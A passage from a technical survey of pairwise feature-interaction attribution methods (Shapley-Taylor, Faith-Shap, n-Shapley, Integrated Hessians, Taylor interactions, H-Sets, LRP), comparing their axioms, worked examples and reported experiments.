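What singles out this policy is the interaction distribution axiom. It concerns functions that equal 1 when all members of a set T are present and 0 otherwise. In an explanation of order k, the axiom gives a score of zero to every subset of T that is smaller than both T and k. The uniqueness proof considers one such function at a time:

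- The dummy axiom gives zero to every set that includes a feature outside T.
- If T has fewer than k features, the new axiom leaves only T itself, and efficiency gives T the whole effect.
- If T has k or more features, only its subsets of exactly k features remain. Symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes them sum to 1.

Every v is a weighted sum of these functions, so linearity determines the scores for all other models. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the top-order scores mix effects of different sizes. Raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

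### The Taylor series behind the name

The name refers to a Taylor series of g, Owen's multilinear extension. Give every feature the same probability t of staying in the input and write G(t) = g(t, …, t), so that G(0) = v(∅) and G(1) is v of the full set. Taylor's theorem, with the remainder as an integral, states that

G(1) − G(0) = G′(0) + ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − t) G″(t) dt

The term G′(0) is the sum of the partial derivatives of g at the point where every feature is absent. Each of these derivatives is v(i) − v(∅), the Shapley-Taylor score of a single feature. Because g is linear in each probability separately, only mixed derivatives contribute to G″, and each pair appears twice. The remainder therefore splits into one integral per pair:

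ST(i, j) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of 2(1 − t) × ∂²g/∂z_i∂z_j, evaluated at (t, …, t), dt

SII is the same integral without the factor 2(1 − t), which falls from 2 when every feature is missing to 0 when every feature is present. In the earlier model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the mixed derivative for features 1 and 2 is 1 + t, so their Shapley-Taylor score is 4/3, while their SII is 3/2. The other two pairs score 1/3 each and the single features score 1 each, so the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the output of 5.

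The single scores are thus exact Taylor terms, and the pair scores make up the remainder. The series expands g in the probabilities of keeping features. Expanding the model in its input values instead gives different scores.

The 2020 paper applied the index to three models, all small by current standards. In a sentiment model for film reviews, the negation in "won't be disappointed" had a pair score of 0.778, as a fraction of the total change in output. In a review that opened with "A crisp", those two words had a pair score of 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect alone. In a random forest for Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, with pair scores opposite in sign to the features' own effects. In a question-answering model, the word "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the passage. For the two text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues first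 selected a few influential words with a single-feature method and computed pair scores only among those, so they could have missed words that matter only in combination.

### Faith-Shap: the best-fitting formula

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of Shapley values, which are also the coefficients of a best linear approximation to v. If every v(S) has to be approximately the sum of the scores of the features in S, a weighted least-squares fit returns the Shapley values. Faith-Shap keeps this criterion and adds terms for pairs. Among all possible scores e, it takes those that minimize

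Σ over all S of μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ over the empty set, singles and pairs T ⊆ S of e(T) ]²

with the weights

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

for every set except the empty and the full one. Those two have infinite weight, which means that the formula must match them exactly. The score of the empty set is therefore v(∅), and the other scores sum to the rest of the prediction. With four features, a set of one or three features has weight 1/4 and a set of two has weight 1/8.

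A weighted fit of this kind satisfies linearity with any weights. It satisfies symmetry only if the weights depend only on the size of the set, and efficiency only if the empty and full sets have infinite weight. Tsai and colleagues prove that exactly one index of this kind satisfies these three axioms and the dummy axiom, and that it uses the weights above. Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values also satisfy all four axioms, but the theorem excludes them because they are not best fits.

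In terms of Möbius coefficients, the Faith-Shap score of a set S in an explanation of order k is:

e(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] × C(k, |S|) × Σ over all T ⊃ S with |T| > k of [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] × m(T)

At order 2, Faith-Shap takes each joint effect of t ≥ 3 features, adds 6/(t(t + 1)) of it to every pair of those features and subtracts 2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) of it from every single feature. For a triple, these shares are 1/2 and −1/6, the same as under n-Shapley values. The two methods therefore agree at order 2 in any model whose interactions involve at most three features. The smallest AND on which they differ has four features.

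The Faith-Shap pair score is also an average of the mixed derivative along the diagonal. Its weight is 6t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2 and zero at both ends, so contexts with about half of the features present count most.

Tsai and colleagues tested Faith-Shap on a BERT language model that classified the first two sentences of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their pair score was 0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their pair score was −0.375.

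### The AND of four features compared

The mixed derivative of the four-feature AND is t² on the diagonal. Averaging t² with the weights 1, 2(1 − t) and 6t(1 − t) gives pair scores of 1/3, 1/6 and 3/10, respectively, and efficiency then determines the single-feature scores.

| Index of order 2 | Each single | Each pair | Four singles + six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley (based on SII) | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
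| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 + 9/5 = 1 |

The negative scores for single features make more sense if one uses all the scores as a formula to predict the output for smaller sets. For example, a set of three features contains three pairs, so Faith-Shap predicts 3 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.3 = 0.3.

| Features present | AND | n-Shapley | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
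|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND stays at zero until all four features are present. A formula with only single and pair terms cannot match this because its output is a quadratic function of the number of features. To reach 1 at four features while staying fairly low at three, the curve has to bend upward so sharply that it first dips below zero. The score of −1/5 is the slope of that dip and does not mean that any feature lowers the output of the AND.

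Shapley-Taylor avoids the dip and is exact for one feature, but it predicts half of the full effect when three features are present, where the true output is still zero. With the Faith-Shap weights, the squared errors in the table sum to about 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for n-Shapley values and 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap is guaranteed the lowest sum because it minimizes this measure, but its advantage over n-Shapley values is small here and grows with the size of the AND. With ten features, each single feature scores −0.4 under n-Shapley values and about −0.15 under Faith-Shap.

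### When all three indices agree

If a model has no effects of more than two features, all three order-2 indices return the Möbius coefficients because there are no higher-order effects to redistribute. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this more generally for a sum of functions that each depend on at most n features, called a generalized additive model of order n. Under interventional removal, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n are all equal and recover the model's components, because a function of n features does not depend on any other feature and so cannot create a joint effect among n + 1. Under conditional removal, the theorem also requires independent features.

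The recovered components depend on the removal rule, as in the fever-and-cough model, but the theorem covers even models with very irregular curves. At order 1, it implies that Shapley values exactly describe any model without interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model of travel data. For the feature they plotted, the approximate Shapley values from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

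The theorem also gives a test for effects that involve more than two features. If the exact Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order 2 differ for a prediction, the model must have such an effect there. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that there is none, because such effects can cancel when they have opposite signs.

Many models do have such effects. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the interactions in several standard classifiers on four tabular datasets. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases, had very large interactions but tended to be less accurate than additive models without interactions. A more accurate model therefore does not always need a higher-order explanation.

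Estimation errors in v can also look like interactions. In another experiment, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated v from random samples for a checkerboard pattern with a single joint effect. With too few samples, spurious effects appeared among smaller sets of features. For a pattern in three features, these disappeared as the sample grew. For a pattern in seven features, the joint effect was detectable, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples.

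*InstaSHAP* proves a converse for conditional removal, that order-k Faith-Shap can answer every question about a class of models only if the class contains no interactions among more than k features. For ordinary Shapley values, it recommends training an additive model on the same data and being wary of the scores if that model cannot match the original's accuracy. The same reasoning suggests comparing an order-2 explanation with an additive model that includes pairs of features.

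### The game with eleven players

Tsai and colleagues argue against Shapley-Taylor using a game in which eleven people can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group S of two or more produces v(S) = |S| − p × C(|S|, 2), which is one unit per person minus p for every pair, because two people may fail to cooperate. At p = 0.2, five people produce 3 units, but eleven people form 55 pairs and produce 11 − 11 = 0.

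| Index of order 2 | Single, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The n-Shapley row follows from the ordinary Shapley values and SII scores that Tsai and colleagues report. The Faith-Shap scores are close to the rule that generated the game, which adds one unit per person and subtracts p per pair. At p = 0.2, the Shapley-Taylor scores are all zero, as they would be if no group produced anything. At p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives pairs a positive score, although each additional pair reduces the output once a group has formed.

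The zeros follow from the definition. Each person produces nothing alone, so each single score is zero. The full group also produces nothing, so efficiency requires the pair scores to sum to zero, and symmetry makes them all equal. The output of groups of two to ten people does not affect the scores. Tsai and colleagues conclude that Shapley-Taylor can be arbitrarily unfaithful to those groups.

The game is, however, a hard test for Shapley-Taylor in particular, because it departs from a quadratic rule only for groups of one, and this index takes its single scores from those groups. If one person alone produced one unit, the recovery theorem would apply and all three indices would give exactly 1 and −p. Faith-Shap also has its largest error for groups of one, where its formula predicts 0.95 and the true output is 0. Shapley-Taylor's single score of 0 would therefore be more useful to an employer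 deciding whether to hire just one worker.

Their second game is built the same way. A family of eleven invests in wind turbines and already owns one, so a single participant earns 3 units at no cost. A larger group of s people earns 2s − 2 ln(s + 1), and after the second person, each new member adds more than the one before. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the logarithm, but the published scores fit the version given here.) The Shapley-Taylor pair score is −0.29 because the payoff of 3 inflates each individual's score and the pair scores must offset this. Faith-Shap gives the pairs +0.07, in line with the rising returns among larger groups.

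### Choosing between the indices

Dhamdhere and colleagues have a reasonable argument for Shapley-Taylor in the opposite kind of case. In a majority vote, no feature can produce a majority alone, so the index gives all the credit to pairs. In a vote of three, Faith-Shap gives each voter 1/3 and each pair 0, the same scores it gives for a model that adds 1/3 per vote. Shapley-Taylor scores below the top order also stay the same when the order increases, so a single feature has the same score at orders 2, 3 and 4, whereas its Faith-Shap score can change each time.

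Faith-Shap is better for predicting what the model will do after several features are removed. Even then, which scores fit best depends on how much weight each set of features gets. Tsai and colleagues also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights all sets equally and gives up efficiency. In the eleven-player game at p = 0.2, it gives each single player 1.08, each pair −0.213, and the empty group −0.24, although the empty group's true output is 0. These scores fit the middle-sized groups well, but they don't add up to the prediction.

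Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that different combinations of criteria single out different methods, so users have to decide on their goal first. This seems right for order-2 explanations. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to know what each feature does alone and how much is left over for combinations. Faith-Shap suits a reader who wants a short formula for the model's response to missing features. N-Shapley values are convenient because anyone with a SHAP interaction table already has them, but their negative single-feature scores can be the largest in magnitude of the three methods.

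Recent work has not settled on one index. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap side by side as efficient extensions of the Shapley value. In *TT-FSI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call Faith-Shap "the principled choice when explanation fidelity matters" and develop a faster exact algorithm for it. Hasegawa and Okada (2025) do similar work for Shapley-Taylor in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*. *Beyond Global Alignment* (2026) uses order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores during training to teach a retrieval system which words of a description match which parts of a recorded human movement.

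Other researchers use pair scores that don't satisfy efficiency. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, test their estimator mainly on SII and the Banzhaf interaction index. They use order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores to explain how CLIP, a model that compares images with text, matches a picture to its caption. These scores need not sum to the similarity that CLIP computes.

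## Pair scores from Taylor expansions and second derivatives

The Shapley-based scores use only the model's outputs with each feature either kept or removed. If the model is differentiable, its second derivatives also measure joint effects, because they describe how the slope for one feature changes with the value of another.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near one point by a polynomial whose coefficients are derivatives at that point. Write Δi = x_i − b_i for the difference between the input and the baseline b, f_i for the first derivative of the model with respect to feature i, and f_ij for its second derivative with respect to i and j. The expansion around the baseline, up to second order, is:

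f(x) ≈ f(b) + Σ over i of [ f_i(b) Δi + ½ f_ii(b) Δi² ] + Σ over pairs i < j of f_ij(b) Δi Δj

The squared terms belong to single features, since they would appear even if only one feature changed. The last sum has one cross term, f_ij(b) Δi Δj, for each pair. This term has the same units as the output and can serve as a pair score. For the product x1x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the cross term is 1, which equals the Möbius coefficient m(12). The matrix of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

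If the model is a polynomial of degree two, the expansion is exact and the cross term equals the pair difference in every context. In general, for a smooth model with two features, the pair difference is an integral:

m(12) = ∫ from b1 to x1 ∫ from b2 to x2 of f12(y1, y2) dy2 dy1

It adds up the second derivative over the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input. The cross term uses the second derivative at one corner and treats it as constant across the rectangle.

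### A steep AND

The model f = σ(20(x1 + x2 − 1.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is close to an AND. Its output is about 0.99995 at (1, 1), about 0.00005 when only one feature is 1, and practically zero at (0, 0). The pair difference from the baseline (0, 0) is therefore 0.9999. The second derivative is

f12 = 400 × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) × (1 − 2σ(u)), with u = 20(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

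At (1, 1), u is 10 and f12 is −0.018, which has the wrong sign and is about 55 times too small in magnitude. At the baseline, f12 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is also far too small. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), f12 stays close to zero for most of the way, rises to about 38 at 72% of the distance, falls to about −38 at 78%, and returns to almost zero.

The value at (1, 1) correctly describes the effect of tiny changes there. The output has nearly reached its maximum, so raising one feature slightly leaves even less for the other to add, as in an OR. Explaining why the output is 1 and not 0 requires comparing outputs across larger changes in the features. Confident classifiers are often in such flat regions, where the model is called saturated.

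### Networks without second derivatives

Networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For example, the model max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, but its Hessian is zero almost everywhere.

The usual solution is to replace ReLU with the softplus function when computing the explanation:

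softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is a bump around z = 0 with height β/4 and area 1, so the sudden change of slope at ReLU's kink becomes a finite curvature. A larger β makes softplus more similar to ReLU and the bump narrower. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) replace ReLU with softplus in trained networks without retraining them. They cite earlier work proving that this changes the outputs and the single-feature scores very little. Their printed formula for softplus has −βz in the exponent, which would give a decreasing function.

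The steep AND remains a problem after smoothing, because with β = 10 the second derivative of the softplus version of max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) is only about 0.0005. To include the region around the kink, a score has to integrate over many points. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound, growing with β², on the number of points needed. In random networks with five and ten hidden layers, a smaller β also reduced this number, especially with ten layers. However, a smaller β also makes the smoothed model differ more from the original. At z = 0, where ReLU is 0, softplus is 0.07 with β = 10 and 0.69 with β = 1.

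### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients, a single-feature method from 2017, already deals with saturation by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φ_i(x) = Δi × ∫ from 0 to 1 of f_i(b + αΔ) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, which corresponds to efficiency. Each score φ_i is a differentiable function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients a second time, to φ_i instead of f, in a method they call Integrated Hessians. The result, Γ_ij, measures how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i.

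The derivation takes two steps. First, differentiate φ_i with respect to a different feature x_j. The chain rule brings out a factor α:

∂φ_i/∂x_j = Δi × ∫ from 0 to 1 of α f_ij(b + αΔ) dα

Next, average this derivative over the points b + βΔ on the line and multiply by Δj. (This β is a position on the line and has nothing to do with softplus.) At such a point, Δi becomes βΔi and b + αΔ becomes b + αβΔ, which gives the off-diagonal cells:

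Γ_ij = Δi Δj × ∫∫ αβ f_ij(b + αβΔ) dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. On the diagonal, the factor Δi in front of φ_i also depends on x_i, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γ_ii = Δi × ∫∫ f_i(b + αβΔ) dα dβ + Δi² × ∫∫ αβ f_ii(b + αβΔ) dα dβ

Only the product s = αβ matters for the position on the line. The off-diagonal formula therefore reduces to a single integral:

Γ_ij = Δi Δj × ∫ from 0 to 1 of s ln(1/s) f_ij(b + sΔ) ds

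The weight s ln(1/s) is zero at both ends, peaks 37% of the way along and integrates to 1/4. For the steep AND, each of the two off-diagonal cells is about 0.18, so the pair's score is about +0.36. This score has the right sign, unlike the derivative at the input.

The table has the same form as the SHAP interaction table, and Janizek and colleagues show that it satisfies these axioms:

- All cells sum to f(x) − f(b), and each row sums to the feature's integrated gradients score.
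- A feature with zeros in all its off-diagonal cells has its full score on the diagonal.
- If the input and the baseline differ only in features i and j, all cells that involve other features are zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function have the same table, and the table of a weighted sum of networks is the weighted sum of their tables.
- Features that the model treats identically, and that have the same input and baseline values, have the same interactions with every other feature.

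The table is also symmetric if the second derivatives are continuous. Unlike the Shapley interaction index, the scores do not satisfy the recursive axiom. Janizek and colleagues think the choice between that axiom and completeness is subjective.

If no single baseline is suitable, one can average the table over many baselines from the training data. Computing the integrals usually took fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

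### Half of a product on the diagonal

For f = x1x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, f12 is 1 everywhere, so Γ12 is the integral of αβ, which is 1/4. On the diagonal, f11 is zero, but the first-order term is also the integral of αβ. All four cells are therefore 1/4:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The pair receives only half of the total, although neither feature has any effect alone. The SHAP table for the same model has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in each of the other cells.

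Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think this violates a basic requirement they call the baseline test for interactions, under which an explanation of order 2 should assign a pure joint effect of two features entirely to that pair. They also derive how Integrated Hessians divides any product of powers. If feature i is raised to the power m_i and the powers sum to M, the feature's diagonal cell gets m_i²/M² of the total, and the pair (i, j) gets 2m_i m_j/M² over its two cells.

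These shares depend heavily on the powers. For x1¹⁰⁰x2 at (1, 1), the pair gets 2% of the total and the diagonal cell of feature 1 gets 98%. When inputs can only be 0 or 1, this model is an AND, just like x1x2, and the two models differ only at intermediate values. For single-feature scores, integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value splits the effect equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn see this sensitivity to the powers as an advantage of integrated gradients. The sensitivity is reasonable for a feature that can take intermediate values, such as a dose, but for a feature that is either present or absent, it makes the scores depend on inputs that never occur.

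The diagonal is defensible if Γ_ij is meant to explain the integrated gradients score of feature 1. For the product, that score is x1x2/2, which depends equally on x1 and x2, so an equal split is right. However, Janizek and colleagues also call the diagonal a "main effect" from which the interactions have been subtracted. That name makes the 1/4 misleading, because the effect of feature 1 alone is zero.

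Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that first gives each individual feature and each pair its own Möbius coefficient, computed from the same baseline, and then uses Integrated Hessians only to divide the remainder. The product x1x2 then goes entirely to the pair. For a three-way product, each individual feature still gets 1/9 and each pair 2/9, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and the individual features nothing.

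The problem is more severe at higher orders. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, treat integrated gradients as an operator that turns one function into another. Applying it twice gives Integrated Hessians, and applying it three times gives scores for triples. For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), each application splits the credit equally among the three features, so each of the 27 cells in the three-dimensional table is 1/27. Only six cells involve three different features, so the triple gets 6/27, or 22%, of an effect that comes entirely from the three features acting together.

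Experiments by Butler and colleagues suggest that the tables are still useful for finding which features interact. They drew 500 samples from the formula 3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8 with added noise, and fitted a smooth regression model. The second- and third-order scores recovered the expected interactions. In a model fitted to house prices in Taipei, they found that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acted jointly, but they examined only three houses and had no known interactions to check this against.

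### An OR with the wrong sign

Integrated Hessians can also confuse an OR with an AND. Suppose a model depends only on x1 + x2 and jumps from 0 to 1 at some point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If s is the fraction of the distance at which the jump occurs, the single-integral formula gives the pair a total of

Γ12 + Γ21 = (1 + ln s) / 2

The model is an AND if the jump comes after the halfway point and an OR if it comes before. But the formula changes sign at s = 0.37, not at 0.5, so an OR that switches on between 37% and 50% of the way has a positive score. For the steep OR σ(20(x1 + x2 − 0.8)), the two cells total +0.04, while the pair difference is −0.96.

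This is because both features increase together along the straight line, while the pair difference compares the output at (1, 1) with the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are not on the line. The straight line is also a convention. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives for single-feature scores, such as paths that adapt to the model and paths through blurred versions of an image. A different path uses second derivatives from other regions, so it can give a different pair score.

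### Tests of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues compared the method with the Shapley interaction index, with the Hessian at the input, and with two methods that use the network's internal structure. In one experiment, they trained a small network on five independent, normally distributed features. The target was the sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients of 10, −9, 8 and so on down to −1. A second target used the maximum or minimum of each pair instead of the product. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true terms for individual inputs.

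| Method | Products | Maxima and minima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The Hessian's correlation on products was only 0.008, which suggests that the comparison used the second derivative without multiplying it by x1 and x2. The second derivative of 10x1x2 is always 10, so this multiplication would give the term exactly. The Hessian still ranked the pairs perfectly when the experiment averaged absolute scores over all inputs.

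The low scores in the last column are also partly due to the benchmark, which counts all of max(x1, x2) as an interaction even though much of it consists of single-feature effects. With a baseline of zeros and two positive inputs, the pair difference of max(x1, x2) is −min(x1, x2). A method that isolated the joint effect perfectly would therefore not match the benchmark.

Another test used ten features and a target made of 20 randomly chosen pair terms. Janizek and colleagues replaced the terms with noise, starting with those each method ranked highest, and retrained the network after each step. A better ranking should make the error rise faster. They repeated this for five kinds of pair term, such as products and the cosine of a sum. They write in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods, but report in the appendix that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction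 index did equally well.

In practice, Integrated Hessians is faster than that index when there are many features. It was slower than the alternatives for a few features but scaled better, because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. With 500 features and 1,000 inputs, the sampled index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

They also explained two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive score. A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its pair scores were negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad". Extending "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" raised DistilBERT's confidence in a negative rating only from 99.81% to 99.84%. Pairs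 of these adjectives had positive scores because each adjective added less when the others were present. This is the pattern of an OR for a negative rating, with the sign reversed because the output measures positive sentiment.

In a network trained on 12,362 measurements of drug pairs in leukaemia cells, the scores showed a negative interaction between the drugs venetoclax and artemisinin. External data confirmed that the drugs' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

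### Taylor groups and Möbius coefficients

The second-order cross term leaves out all higher-order terms. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) keeps every term and groups the terms by the features they contain. The terms in x1x2, x1²x2 and x1x2³ all belong to the pair of features 1 and 2, because each disappears if either feature is at its baseline. A term such as x1³ belongs to feature 1 alone. Each term is a Taylor interaction effect, and J(S) is the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in S.

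These sums are equal to the Möbius coefficients for the same baseline, provided that the series converges to the model at the input and at every version of it with features removed. The proof is short:

1. Set all features outside a set T to their baseline values, so that the output is v(T).
2. Every term that contains a feature outside T now has a factor of zero. All other terms stay the same.
3. The output is therefore v(T) = Σ over all S ⊆ T of J(S), where J(∅) is the baseline output f(b).
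4. This holds for every T. The Möbius coefficients are the only numbers with this property, since one can solve for them in order of size, starting with the empty set. Hence J(S) = m(S).

The theorem implies that every index built from Möbius coefficients is also a rule for distributing Taylor terms, as long as v uses a fixed baseline. For example, Shapley-Taylor treats the terms in x1x2 and x1²x2 alike because both involve the same pair of features.

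For f = x1x2 + x1²x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, both terms belong to the pair, so J(12) = 2. This matches the Möbius coefficient 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The second derivative is 1 + 2x1, which is 1 at the baseline and 3 at the input. Its average over the square between them is 2. The next table compares the scores for this model with those for the product and the two steep rules.

| Model at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Cross term at the baseline | Second derivative at the input | Integrated Hessians, both cells | Möbius coefficient |
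|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| x1x2 + x1²x2 | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Steep AND | 0.00 | −0.018 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Steep OR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

The convergence condition fails for the steep AND at (1, 1). Its Taylor series around (0, 0) converges only while x1 + x2 is below about 1.51, because the sigmoid has singularities at certain complex numbers. At (1, 1), x1 + x2 is 2, and the terms for the pair do not add up to any number, even though the Möbius coefficient is well defined. Softplus has the same problem when β is large. The equality between Taylor groups and Möbius coefficients is therefore least useful for the models that most resemble logical rules. For these, it is safer to compute the coefficient directly from four outputs of the model.

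### How fourteen methods divide the groups

Deng and colleagues use the groups to compare fourteen methods for scoring single features. The methods differ in which terms they include and in how they divide a joint effect. Four of them give these scores for x1x2 + x1²x2 at (1, 1):

| Method | Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slope at the input times the feature's value | 3 | 2 | 5 |
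| Occlusion | Each feature gets the whole of every group it belongs to | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Shares in proportion to the powers | 7/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, counts an effect among three features three times. Gradient × input includes only first-order terms, in an expansion around the input instead of the baseline. Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, also uses only first-order terms, but for features inside the network. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and prediction difference does the same for occlusion. Occlusion of a whole image patch credits each pixel with the effects of every other pixel in the patch. The remaining methods pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, and the analysis of most of them covers a single layer.

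The methods are judged by three principles: the terms a method uses should approximate the model well, a feature should receive a share only of effects it takes part in, and the shares of each effect should add up to that effect. Six methods satisfy all three, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and expected gradients. The principles allow an effect to be shared equally or proportionally, and this choice is the main difference between Shapley-based and gradient-based scores.

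Deng and colleagues also checked seven of their formulas on models of handwritten digits. In a three-layer network with sigmoid units, the scores from the formulas differed from the actual scores by less than 3%. This is a weak test of higher-order effects because the formulas included only first- and second-order terms, and the baseline was the input plus random noise, so the expansion covered a shorter distance than it would from an ordinary baseline such as a blank image.

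Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a related result that covers pair scores. If a method is linear and its scores for a model's Taylor polynomials converge to its scores for the model itself, then the method is completely determined by how it divides products of powers. Choosing a gradient-based pair score for a smooth model therefore means deciding how to divide these products, for instance how much of x1²x2 should go to the pair x1 and x2.

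### Second derivatives in image classifiers

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels, then scores each group with a separate method based on first derivatives. An automatic segmentation tool first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the search starts from the pixel with the highest integrated gradients score and adds pixels whose second derivative with it exceeds 0.5. It then continues from the most strongly interacting pixel, up to a maximum of 2,000 pixels per group.

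They restrict the Hessian in this way because saturation can make it underestimate interactions. But saturation can also prevent the method from finding a pair in the first place. At (1, 1), the second derivative of the steep AND is −0.018, far below the threshold. The threshold excludes all negative values, so pixels that substitute for each other do not qualify. The group scores use absolute values, which removes the sign that would distinguish an AND from an OR. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns, and used a different formula to smooth ReLU.

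They tested H-Sets on four networks and two image collections, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs called CUB. They measured success by how much accuracy the network lost when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. The table includes the best of the five other methods in the main comparison and a version of H-Sets that starts from random pixels in the same regions.

| Images and network | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start | Best other method |
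|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

H-Sets had the highest score in all eight cases. When it started from random pixels instead, it scored below the best other method every time, so its advantage depends on the integrated gradients scores used to choose the starting pixels. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made little difference for MobileNet on ImageNet, with scores staying between 0.37 and 0.41. These results support using H-Sets to highlight important regions of an image, but they are weak evidence that the second derivatives identify which pixels the network combines.

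## Pair relevance by layer-by-layer propagation

Derivatives of a whole deep network make poor explanations, because second derivatives vanish in ReLU networks and first derivatives get noisier with every added layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that works one layer at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the input features.

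Let a_j be the activation of neuron j, w_jk its weight in the input of neuron k one layer up, and R_k the relevance of neuron k. The simplest rule is:

R_j = Σ over k of [ a_j w_jk / Σ over i of a_i w_ik ] × R_k

Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions to it. If the network has no bias terms, the feature scores sum to the output.

### One expansion per neuron

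Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived rules of this kind from Taylor expansions. An expansion of the whole network needs a root point, meaning an input close to the real one for which the output is zero. For a building detector, this could be the same photograph with the building blurred. Finding the nearest root point of a deep network takes a slow search that can fail. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with one for each neuron, where root points are easy to compute. For a ReLU neuron k it works as follows:

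1. Write the relevance as R_k = a_k c_k and treat c_k as a constant.
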